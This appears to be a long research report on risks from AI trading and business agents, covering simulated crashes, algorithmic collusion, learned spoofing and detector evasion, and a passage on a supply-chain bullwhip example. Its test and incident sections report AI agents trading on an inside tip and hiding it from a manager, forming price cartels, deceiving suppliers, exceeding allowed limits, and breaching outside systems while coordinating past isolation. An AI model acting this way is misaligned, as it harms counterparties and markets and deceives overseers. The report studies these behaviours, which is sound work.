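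That result assumes the bad news comes all at once. If the value kept falling for days, an early seller would do better than someone whose agent had stopped trading. Investors who trade with borrowed money also can't always halt, because the lender may sell their positions, as the crypto exchanges did in October 2025.

Loss limits are harder to set for options. Wang and Saxena describe a trader who sells a put option, which obliges the trader to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the option's buyer chooses to sell. The trader also buys a second put, which gives the trader the right to sell the shares at $95 each. The trader receives a net $1 per share and can lose at most $400. If an agent leaves out the second put, the possible loss is $9,900. A limit on the agent's spending would not catch the difference, so they recommend calculating the largest possible loss on the whole position before sending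 any order. They did not test an agent that traded options.

### The cost of false halts

An automatic freeze sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In an hour without a shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. The Gemini agents were stopped more often because they traded more. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Even with the higher threshold, the freeze and hard limits together kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

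The position limit reduced trading more than the freeze did. The limit was 300 shares, the number each agent already held, so agents could not buy. With both controls on, Gemini agents' trading fell from 9.8 to 4.1 percent of their holdings per hour. Raising the limit to 600 shares returned trading to 9.8 percent and barely changed the protection.

False halts would probably be more common on a real exchange. The simulation's random price changes follow a bell curve, in which large moves are very rare, while real share prices jump or drop sharply much more often. A broker would have to raise the threshold to avoid constant interruptions and accept a slower response to real trouble.

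### Different cycles, different models and deeper markets

If similarity causes the crashes, agents that differ more should be safer. The researchers tested several kinds of difference with the headline shock.

| Change to the DeepSeek agents | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 92% | 100% |
| The three models in equal numbers | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor, such as day traders and retirees | 4% | 100% |
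| Decision cycles from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the three models barely reduced the fall after the headline, because all three usually sold on it. Mixing helped more in the large sell-off, because Luna did not react to prices. With 400 agents, the fall was 12.8 percent instead of 17.3 percent. A firm that buys its model from a different supplier therefore gains some protection only if that model reacts differently to the event.

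Instructions can also override a model's normal behavior, even when that behavior seemed safe. Luna agents normally ignored price changes, but when the researchers told a fifth of 400 Luna agents to act as momentum traders, who follow the direction of the market, the group turned every small sell-off into a flash crash.

Varying the agents' timing worked best, because spreading orders over ten minutes gave the value traders time to buy. This is encouraging because real agents would not all run on the same cycle. However, varied timing only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash, and 600 agents with varied cycles still crashed the market in 97 percent of runs.

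The number of agents needed to crash the market also grows with its depth, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price. In markets two, five and ten times deeper, 300 agents for each unit of depth caused a crash in at least 96 percent of runs, so a market five times deeper needed 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1 percent of the 150,000 or more agent accounts that the broker Robinhood reported by September 2026. But those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same stock and act on the same model's decisions. If the pattern held far beyond the depths they tested, a stock 100 times deeper would need 30,000 such accounts. The danger is therefore much greater for shares in small companies than for shares in the largest ones.

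### What published agent designs contain

The controls that worked in the simulation are mostly missing from academic designs for trading agents. Wang and Saxena rated 15 designs from published papers. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, and no design both recorded the source of its news and checked that news against a second source. Fourteen of the 15 took news as an input, and 12 reported using models from the GPT-4 family, which makes the agents more likely to react the same way.

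Seven of the designs had released code, none of which enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. Some of it also lacked protections that the papers described. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent for managing risk, but the released program has neither. FinMem's released program has a cautious mode, but its developers had switched it off.

However, none of the seven programs can send an order to a broker. They are research prototypes, and anyone who connected one to a real account would trade through a broker that must apply its own pre-trade limits. Orders as small as the simulated ones would usually pass those limits. The audit is good evidence that these developers left risk control to someone else, but much weaker evidence about the systems that trading firms run.

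The ratings involve some judgement too. The researchers showed another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, their ratings of the papers before having it examine the code. They ran it three times on each program, and people then checked its disagreements against the code. A separate automated search confirmed that none of the programs could place orders.

### How far the simulated crashes apply to real markets

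The market's recovery is built into the simulation because value traders always know that the share is worth $100, never run out of money and never leave. In 2010, many of the firms that usually buy left the market. The simulation copies part of that effect by making each order move the price further, but it can't produce a price that fails to recover or a buyer that goes bankrupt. Of the three tests of containment, it provides some evidence on prices and investors' losses, but almost none on harm to other institutions.

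The agents also never adapt to the controls. Their probabilities stay the same whether or not a freeze is possible, so they don't sell early to avoid it, stop just short of the threshold or move to another market. The theoretical models of halts suggest that real traders do some of these things. The success of the freeze is therefore some evidence that simple checks can contain agents that make the same mistake together, but it doesn't show whether the checks would still work if the agents learned to avoid them.

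No one supervises the simulated agents either. Gong expects that in the near term financial agents will mostly assist people or carry out narrow tasks under human control. A person who had to approve each sale might question an unsourced headline, or might approve the sale within seconds because everyone else seemed to be selling.

### Runs on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a paper by the economists Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, used a different simulation to study whether AI investors would all withdraw from a fund at once. Each investor chose whether to keep its money in the fund or take it out, and the fund could fail if too many others left. The paper compared two kinds of AI investor. Q-learning programs learn by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of the payoff from each action, while the language models reasoned from a written description of the situation.

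When the fund's investments were sound enough to survive even if everyone left, no investor had a reason to leave. The language models stayed, but all the Q-learning investors withdrew. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' summary for the European Central Bank, attributes the withdrawals to the "hot stove effect". Suppose staying pays $120 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, while leaving always pays $100. Staying is better on average, at $108. But a program that gets nothing early lowers its estimate of what staying pays and starts to leave. It then rarely stays often enough to correct the estimate.

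The language models had trouble coordinating when the fund was neither clearly safe nor clearly doomed. In that range, each model's best choice was to do what the others did. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about the others, so some left and some stayed. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' predictions became more alike and they made the same choice. The Q-learning programs did not respond to this information.

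These results differ from the simulated crashes, in which language models nearly all sold together. This is probably because the headline gave the models an obvious reason to sell, while the description of the fund gave them no reason to expect one outcome over the other. If so, language models act most alike when the news is dramatic, which is when selling together does the most damage.

The summary suggests that circuit breakers could help curb excessive withdrawals, but reports no test of one. A halt might not stop the Q-learning programs from withdrawing, since they withdrew because of what they had learned earlier and would be just as likely to do so when trading resumed.

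### Copying others and reacting to the same news

Traders can herd by copying one another or by reacting separately to the same information. The Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment in which language models copied others less than finance professionals had. That experiment concerns the first kind of herding, so it offers little reassurance about the second. The agents that sold on the false headline reacted to it separately, and would have sold even if they had been alone in the market.

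Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters was equally correlated, their correlation was about 0.68, higher than the 0.5 in the worked example of 100 trading agents. They also cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which language models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. The more capable models acted more alike. If that holds generally, improving the models won't make their behavior more varied.

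Central banks have started to build their own simulation. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which began in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with ones that run on language models. It will examine how each kind divides its money between investments, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. A poster for the project adds that it will study whether the agents amplify stress and how interventions change their behaviour. The poster doesn't specify the interventions, although the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The project has not yet published results.

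## Simulated markets: collusion and manipulation that trigger no halt

The simulated crashes were easy to see because the price fell several percent within minutes. Trading programs can also do harm that barely moves the price, or that keeps it from moving as far as it should. Halts respond to sudden price moves and loss limits respond to losses, so neither would stop a program that steadily makes money at other people's expense. In simulations, rival programs have learned to collude by competing less aggressively, and single programs have learned to manipulate the market without being told to.

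### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Economists first studied this kind of collusion among sellers of goods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as the investors in the fund simulation. It observed past prices, set its own price and received its profit as a reward. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

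The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. The threat of punishment kept prices there. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $150 that day, but the other cuts its price in response, and both earn only $60 a day for the next five days. The shop that undercut first gains $50 and then loses $200. A program that has experienced this pattern often enough stops undercutting, even if it has no concept of a competitor. In the simulations, the punishment ended after a while and prices gradually returned to the high level.

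High prices alone don't prove that programs are colluding in this way. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory of past actions kept prices even higher than programs with memory did. The programs without memory couldn't punish anyone, so they had probably failed to learn the most profitable strategy. A firm would soon replace a program that performed badly, but has little reason to replace one that is doing as well as it can against its competitor.

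### Trading programs that know more than the market

Collusion should be harder for traders, because they can't see each other's orders, only a price that many other people also influence. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether it could happen anyway. In each round of their simulation, a new asset trades once and then pays out, like an option about to expire. There are four kinds of participant:

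- **Informed traders**, two in the main version, know exactly what the asset will pay. Q-learning programs play this part, and their reward is their trading profit.
- **Noise traders** buy or sell at random, for instance because they need cash.
- **Investors who ignore news** buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average and sell when it is above.
- **A market maker** sees the total of the informed and random orders, but not who placed them. It sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

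An informed trader who buys more makes a profit on more units but pushes up the price for both informed traders. Suppose the asset is worth $100 on average and will pay $112 this time, and every 1,000 units that the informed traders buy raise the price by $1. Leaving out the random orders, the researchers' formulas for competition and for a cartel give these results:

| How the two traders behave | Each buys | Price | Each earns |
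|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| They collude partly | 3,500 | $107 | $17,500 |
| They act as a perfect cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One breaks with the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Colluding traders buy less, so the price stays further from the asset's true value. The price moves by $7, compared with $8 in a competitive market, so a halt is less likely. Position limits and loss limits don't help either, because the traders hold smaller positions and make more money.

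Dou and colleagues measured collusion on a scale from 0, for competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. With few random orders and many investors who ignored news, the programs averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulations, which matches the "collude partly" row. Their profits were about 10 percent higher than under competition, close to the maximum of 12.5 percent that a perfect cartel gains in the example.

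Each program earned about 54 in the model's units, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. In a market with far more random orders, each program earned about the same, but the investors who ignored news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. About a tenth of the programs' profit came from collusion. Most of the losses would also occur under competition, because the programs have more information than the people they trade with.

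The more successful the collusion was, the less the price reflected the asset's value and the less liquid the market became. This could also hurt people who never traded with the programs, because investors and companies use prices to judge what things are worth.

### Collusion through punishment

When there were few random orders and many investors who ignored news, the programs learned to punish each other through the price. Dou and colleagues explain the process in four steps:

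1. At first the programs experiment at random, and large orders seem to pay well.
2. As they experiment less, both keep placing large orders. The price moves strongly, profits fall, and each program lowers its estimate of what large orders earn.
3. Occasional experiments reveal that small orders earn more when the previous price moved only moderately. Small orders produce another moderate move, so the pattern repeats.
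4. After a strong price move, large orders are still the better choice. This response acts as a punishment for trading too much.

To test this explanation, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for one round. That program earned more than usual and its competitor earned less. In the next round, both placed large orders and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit from collusion disappeared. This is strong evidence that punishment sustained the collusion, at least in this simulated market.

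### Collusion through a learning mistake

When there were many random orders, or few investors who ignored news, the programs could not infer enough about each other's trading from the price for punishment to work. They still earned more than under competition because of a bias that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", which is like the hot stove effect in the fund simulation. After an unlucky loss on a large order, a program rarely tries one again, so its estimate of the order's value usually stays too low. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order and learns the true value. Large orders depend most on luck, so both programs end up avoiding them.

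In this version, a program forced to trade more earned a higher profit, and its competitor did not respond. A firm that noticed its program was trading too little could change it and keep the extra profit. This kind of collusion therefore looks easier for a competitor to break than collusion through punishment.

The two mechanisms also need different remedies. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting programs' memory or complexity may prevent punishment but make the learning mistake worse.

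### Manipulation that programs learned from profit

Sarao spoofed on purpose, but a program can learn to spoof because it is profitable. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained a trading program in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other automated traders. The program's reward was the gain or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small cost for every message it sent to the exchange. It chose from a short list of ordinary actions, such as buying, selling and cancelling orders, and learned by itself that spoofing earned the most. The short list made spoofing easier to discover, so the experiment doesn't show how often a program with more choices would spoof.

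Byrd had already trained a detector on order sequences from another trader, which he had programmed to spoof. He then used the detector on the learning program in two ways. One reduced the program's reward in proportion to the detector's confidence, so if the detector gave a 90 percent probability of spoofing, the reward was a tenth of the profit. The other made the program less likely to choose an action that would make its recent orders look like spoofing. The program stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though it earned less than it could have.

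In tests with the deliberate spoofer, the fast traders that watch other people's orders lost money. Slower traders did better than usual, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them as much.

This detector's data identified the trader who placed each order. Public market data are anonymous, so outsiders cannot use them to follow one trader's sequence of orders. Byrd describes a study by Leangarun and colleagues in which a neural network given only completed trades could not detect spoofing. Mendonça and colleagues had better results with a Brazilian broker's private records, which linked each trader's orders.

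A program can also learn to fool a detector. In another experiment that Byrd cites, Wang and colleagues (a different group from Wang and Saxena) trained a spoofing program to disguise itself as a market maker while training a detector to catch it. A detector that works on today's programs may miss later ones, especially if training rewards them for avoiding detection.

Before Byrd's work, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. It also modelled "pinging", which manipulates prices in a similar way but has a different legal status.

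### Whether real programs would have time to learn

Dou and colleagues ran their simulated traders until every program's strategy had stayed the same for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds in total. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take about three to 8,500 years. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on stable strategies, although they began raising prices much earlier.

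Dou and colleagues reply that firms usually train such programs in simulated markets before letting them trade. Their computers could finish all 1,000 simulations of an experiment within six hours. This answers the objection about time, but programs that trained separately might not cooperate when they meet. The learning mistake could carry over more easily from a noisy simulator to a real market because, unlike collusion through punishment, it doesn't depend on how the other program responds.

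Newer methods also learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that two pricing programs could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, or just over two trading days at one round per second. In 36 percent of the simulations, the programs learned punishments that made undercutting for one round unprofitable. In the other 64 percent, undercutting would presumably have been profitable, so the programs learned to collude quickly but not reliably. They also sold goods in a market without random changes in demand, which makes it easier to recognise what a competitor has done.

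### Experiments with language models

Language models' training covers a good deal about prices and competition, so they may need far fewer rounds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two models that took future profits into account set prices 22 percent above the competitive level, while two that took only immediate profit into account set prices barely above it.

The effect shrank quickly as conditions became more realistic. Prices were 11 percent above the competitive level with four patient models and 3 percent above it with five. When two models had access to different data, the increase fell from 22 to 7 percent. A language model and a Q-learning program could not sustain collusion. But prices could end up higher with three models than with two, although the three took longer to coordinate.

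Using different language models may protect less against collusion than mixing a language model with Q-learning. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a simulated market in which five buyers and five sellers traded for 30 rounds. Sellers running on a mixture of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not always collude less than sellers all running on one model. Agents in the basic version could communicate openly, so this experiment is less relevant to silent collusion.

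### Competitors and entry

Collusion also weakens among Q-learning programs as their number grows. Dou and colleagues tested two to nine informed traders. As the number rose, prices became more accurate and the gains from collusion generally fell. Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion with three or four sellers. The danger is therefore greatest in markets where only a few firms have the data and technology to compete.

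In the worked example, if the two programs keep buying 3,500 units each and a third informed trader arrives, the newcomer earns the most by buying 2,500 units. That raises the price from $107 to $109.50 and halves the original programs' profit, to $8,750 each. This can happen without a regulator detecting anything, but the newcomer needs equally good information, and the original programs might learn to cooperate with it too.

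### Which existing checks could catch these harms

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Regulators' existing tools are better suited to dealing with spoofing than with collusion.

A firm could catch spoofing that a program has learned before it reaches the market by running a detector like Byrd's during training or on outgoing orders. Exchanges and regulators can link orders to traders, so they could notice a suspicious pattern within days, but penalties often take years. A US spoofing case also depends on intent. Investigators had Sarao's emails to his programmers, but a program that learned to spoof on its own may leave no such evidence. Byrd notes that the CFTC does not count reckless trading as spoofing,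 so accidental spoofing by a program may not be illegal in the US.

Fee rules act faster, because a charge for cancelled orders makes spoofing less profitable from the first order. The charge has to be large enough to deter spoofing, since Byrd's program learned to spoof even though it paid a small cost for every message. A larger charge would also affect honest market makers, who cancel orders constantly. It would not prevent collusion, in which the programs trade too little but place only genuine orders.

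Competition law is a slow and uncertain remedy for collusion. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and their programs had neither. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling this collusion, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. That is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the word, and a court might agree with him, but the other traders lose the same amount either way.

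Price surveillance might find collusion that competition law can't easily penalize. However, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, and a difference of $1 on a $107 asset is easy to mistake for chance. Ruling out chance would probably take months or years of data from several firms. It would be quicker to repeat the researchers' experiment before a program goes live, by forcing one program in a simulated market to trade more and watching whether the others punish it. Firms already have to test new algorithms, so a regulator could add this test to the requirements. It would detect collusion that depends on punishment but miss collusion caused by the learning mistake, because that kind produces no response.

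## Tests and incidents: AI agents that meet a rule or limit

The programs that learned to collude or spoof had no instructions against it. Other tests restricted how an AI agent could make a profit, using either a rule or a limit. An agent can ignore a rule, such as an instruction not to trade on inside information, but it can't trade past a limit that separate software applies to its orders unless it finds a way around that software.

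### The inside tip

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager at a simulated firm. The model was under pressure to perform and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It knew that management disapproved of insider trading, and nobody told it to lie. GPT-4 traded on the tip, then avoided mentioning the tip when it reported the trade to its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that how often the model made the trade depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from permissive to strongly discouraging.

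A pre-trade limit would probably have allowed this order, since neither its size nor its price needed to be unusual. The relevant check was the manager's review, which relied on the agent's account of why it had traded. Société Générale's control staff made the same mistake when they accepted Kerviel's explanations.

Shkolnikov argues that the experiment does not show a model forming its own intention to deceive, because the researchers supplied the role and the goal. He compares it to a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. That program would trade and hide the fact a quarter of the time without any motive. He would test for a motive by checking whether the model chooses a false answer more often when it protects a gain. His objection is a good reason not to infer much about one model's character, but a compliance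 department would receive a false report whether or not the model had a motive. The objection matters more for predicting how often agents would trade on inside information and hide it under ordinary instructions.

Newer models have often refused. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) gave models 149 prompts based on the same scenario and reports that most responses were refusals. But the scenario has been public since 2023, so later models may have learned to recognise it. The scenario is also narrow. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark with more than 1,500 test cases, lists the original as one task in one setting. *When Agents Collude* (2026) varies the pressure, for example by warning the agent that regulators are watching, and splits the job among three agents to see whether they hide the tip together.

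Schoen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a broader set of 26 tests designed to tempt models into secretly breaking rules. The o3 model still did so 13.0 percent of the time, and o4-mini did so 8.7 percent of the time.

### Vending machines that compete

Vending-Bench, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a vending machine business to manage over a long period. When Petersson (2025) introduced it, the main problem was confusion. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders and sometimes fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. Models have since become much better at running the business, and their conduct is now the bigger concern.

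In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, tries to make the most money and can email the others. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them, according to Inc. Russia.

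Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its runs. It also planned to install a second machine, although the test allowed only one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that at one point it recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

Conduct has varied from model to model, without steady improvement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.8 largely stopped colluding. Fable 5, a later model from the same developer, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In September 2026 three newer models did not collude, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol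 and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games without forming a cartel.

### How common the misconduct was

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines all 2,583 emails between agents in 20 Arena runs with 13 models. Covering every email avoids relying on anecdotes, which tend to feature the worst behaviour. A language model sorted the emails, and ordinary code checked factual claims against the simulator's records. The agents' instructions told them to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion.

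The researchers classed 12.6 percent of the emails, or about 325, as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. About 65 percent of these contained false claims, and about 21 percent, or fewer than 3 percent of all emails, involved collusion. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent, and models that made more money did not have systematically higher rates.

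Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The researchers could read a summary of the agent's reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails. Only 33 of these summaries confirmed a bad intention, and none of the 131 behind false factual claims did. However, a summary can leave out a motive. In addition, 69 emails looked harmless, but the reasoning behind them showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. A person who approved messages by reading them would have missed those 69.

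Agents were also careless with their own bank records, which contradicted all 137 of their false claims about payments. In 73 percent of these cases, the agent had looked at its transactions within the previous simulated day. Reconciliation would work well here, because a supplier can check its own account and see that no money arrived. It would not catch a price-fixing proposal, which creates no mismatch between records.

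An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. This suggests that misconduct can spread between agents, although the study was observational and can't establish the cause. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, even though pressure to perform was central to the 2023 trading test.

### Whether telling an agent the rule helps

A clear instruction can greatly change how agents behave. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a pricing game in which models told to maximise profit but avoid collusion had an average profit gain of zero, plus or minus 0.041. A gain of zero normally means that profits were no higher than competitive levels. The Vending-Bench agents were not told to avoid collusion, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how agents with that instruction would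 act.

An instruction still works only if the agent is willing to follow it, and the agent's reasons for doing so may be fragile. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because it was "risky and probably against the rules", according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. Andon Labs thought the model refused mostly to avoid a punishment built into the simulation, whereas earlier models had more often talked about ethics. If that is right, the model might collude when it expects no punishment.

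The same uncertainty affects every test in which the agent suspects the situation isn't real. The Arena agents knew they were in a simulation. Some may have behaved worse because they thought no person would suffer, and others better because they thought someone was grading them. We can't tell which effect is larger, so we can't reliably estimate from the test how often cartels or refusals would occur in real businesses. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that the results still deserve attention because nobody has shown that current models can tell a game from real life, as people usually can.

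### Real money behind outside limits

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed part of this doubt in *Prediction Arena* by giving six models separate accounts, each with $10,000 of real money. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, the models traded on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events such as tomorrow's temperature or an election result. Each model made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. People monitored the experiment but could not overrule individual trades.

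The researchers enforced the limits in the software between the models and the exchange.

| Limit | What it prevented | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15 percent of the account in one market | Betting everything on one event | Several bets that depend on the same forecast |
| A check that the account could pay for each trade | Borrowing or overspending | Losing the full $10,000 |
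| Separate accounts with no transfers | One model using another's money | Several models making the same mistake |
| A short list of permitted tools | Moving money out or sending orders directly | Bad trades through the permitted route |

All six models lost money, between 16.0 and 30.8 percent each, for a total of about $14,400 of the original $60,000. Zhang and colleagues report no breach of the limits, and their figures are consistent with the 15 percent cap having held. The largest loss on a single settled bet was $928, in an account that never fell much below $8,000, so its cap never fell much below $1,200.

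The limits contained the losses, but they did not stop the models from trading badly. A model that lost the maximum on ten bets in a row would still have about $1,970 of its $10,000, because the cap shrinks with the account. Bets that fail together are more dangerous. Seven positions can use the whole account without breaking the cap, and if all seven depend on the same weather forecast, the model can lose everything in a day. A smaller loss of this kind occurred on 11 February, when several related bets by xAI's Grok 4.20 went wrong at once and its account fell 9 percent in under six hours.

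The safeguards did not include a limit on total losses, which might have stopped the steady decline. A rule that only stopped trading would have been safer than one that sold everything, because forced selling made the simulated crashes worse.

The experiment provides much less evidence about evasion. The researchers did not report how many orders the cap blocked, so it is unclear whether the models reached it often or hardly ever. The models also had few ways around it because they could only trade, search the web and keep notes. They could not open second accounts or alter the records that the researchers compared with the exchange's after every trading cycle. This design is good for containing an agent, but it does not show whether a model with more access would have looked for a way around the cap. The six accounts were also too small to move prices much, so the experiment did not test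 harm to the wider market.

### When agents got past outside limits

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing accessed outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The most prominent case was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That was about nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended, so OpenAI's response can't have stopped it.

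The evaluation group METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. This supports the critics' concern about agents working together to get past safeguards. Anthropic took longer to report its own cases, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026).

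These incidents show that an outside limit depends on the software that enforces it, and that a developer may learn of a failure from the victim. They are weak evidence of how often a trading agent would escape, because the agents at Hugging Face were taking part in a test of hacking ability and had far broader tools than the traders on Kalshi. A financial firm that let an agent write and run its own code would resemble the Hugging Face case more than a firm that let an agent submit orders through a fixed gateway.

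None of the tests set an agent against the working controls of a bank or broker. A firm could do this safely in a copy of its own order system. It would offer the agent a profitable trade that a limit forbids, leave open some realistic ways around the limit, such as a second account or a related product, and count how often the agent used them. It could run the same test with and without telling the agent that these workarounds were forbidden, to see whether the instruction reduces their use.

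## Supply chains: spare stock, second suppliers and automated ordering

Software that orders parts or buys houses can lose as much money as software that trades shares. There is no market-wide halt for these purchases, so companies rely on spare stock, alternative suppliers, budget approval and regular reviews of their accounts. These protections work over weeks or months, which can be fast enough because goods also move slowly.

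### How a small change grows along a chain

Suppose a shop sells 100 crates of beer a week. It buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a factory. Each business keeps enough stock for two weeks, based on the latest week's orders, and deliveries arrive before the next week begins. Then customers start buying 110 crates a week.

1. The shop replaces the 110 crates it sold. Two weeks' stock is now 220 crates instead of 200, so it adds 20 and orders 130.
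2. The wholesaler sees orders of 130 and wants 260 crates in stock. It replaces 130, adds 60 and orders 190.
3. The factory sees orders of 190 and wants 380 crates in stock. It replaces 190, adds 180 and makes 370.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
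| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |

When sales rose by 10 percent, the factory more than tripled its output and then shut for a week. Economists call this amplification the bullwhip effect. Every order followed the same sensible rule, so a check for typing errors would have found nothing wrong.

Under this rule, each business triples the change it sees. If each kept three weeks' stock, it would quadruple the change, so holding extra stock, the usual protection against a missed delivery, can make the swings worse. A spending limit can reduce them. If the wholesaler's manager refused to approve more than 150 crates, the factory would make 250 instead of 370, and the wholesaler would still end the week with 220 crates, exactly two weeks' supply at the new level of sales.

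### Cisco's surplus parts

Cisco, which makes computer networking equipment, bought too many parts in 2000, partly because it had been short of them. In its annual report for the year to July 2001, Cisco said that it bought parts based on demand forecasts. To guard against shortages, it had stockpiled components with long delivery times and committed to buying more. Demand then dropped suddenly. Revenue fell 30 percent from the previous quarter, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001).

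Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for the surplus and later reduced it by $187 million. Over the whole year it set aside $2.77 billion for unwanted stock and purchase commitments, compared with $339 million the year before. It made a net loss of about $1 billion on sales of $22.3 billion.

Cisco found the problem in an accounting review that compared its stock with what it now expected to sell. It announced the charge on 16 April 2001. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said in the announcement that demand had exceeded expectations through most of 2000, so Cisco probably found the problem about four months after demand turned. In the six months to 27 January, it had already set aside $338 million for surplus stock, more than twice the amount a year earlier. But sales had also been growing quickly, so this was not clearly a warning at the time.

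Cisco blamed the sudden fall in demand, while critics, including the journalist Scott Berinato in CIO magazine, blamed its forecasts, which they said assumed continued growth and were inflated by duplicate orders. During a shortage, a customer that needs 100 routers may order 100 from each of two sellers and plan to cancel whichever order arrives later, so a program that adds up the orders will count 200.

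Both explanations are probably partly right. Other telecoms suppliers also suffered that year, so better software would not have saved Cisco from the downturn. But with an accurate count of real demand, Cisco would have had fewer parts to write off. Nobody has published a figure that separates the two causes, and Cisco's managers had chosen to build up stock, so we can't attribute the whole $2.25 billion write-off to an automated failure.

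Cisco easily survived, but some of its suppliers shared the loss because it settled its purchase commitments for $129 million less than it had set aside.

### Zillow's houses

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. It set its offers partly with an algorithm that estimated home values. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

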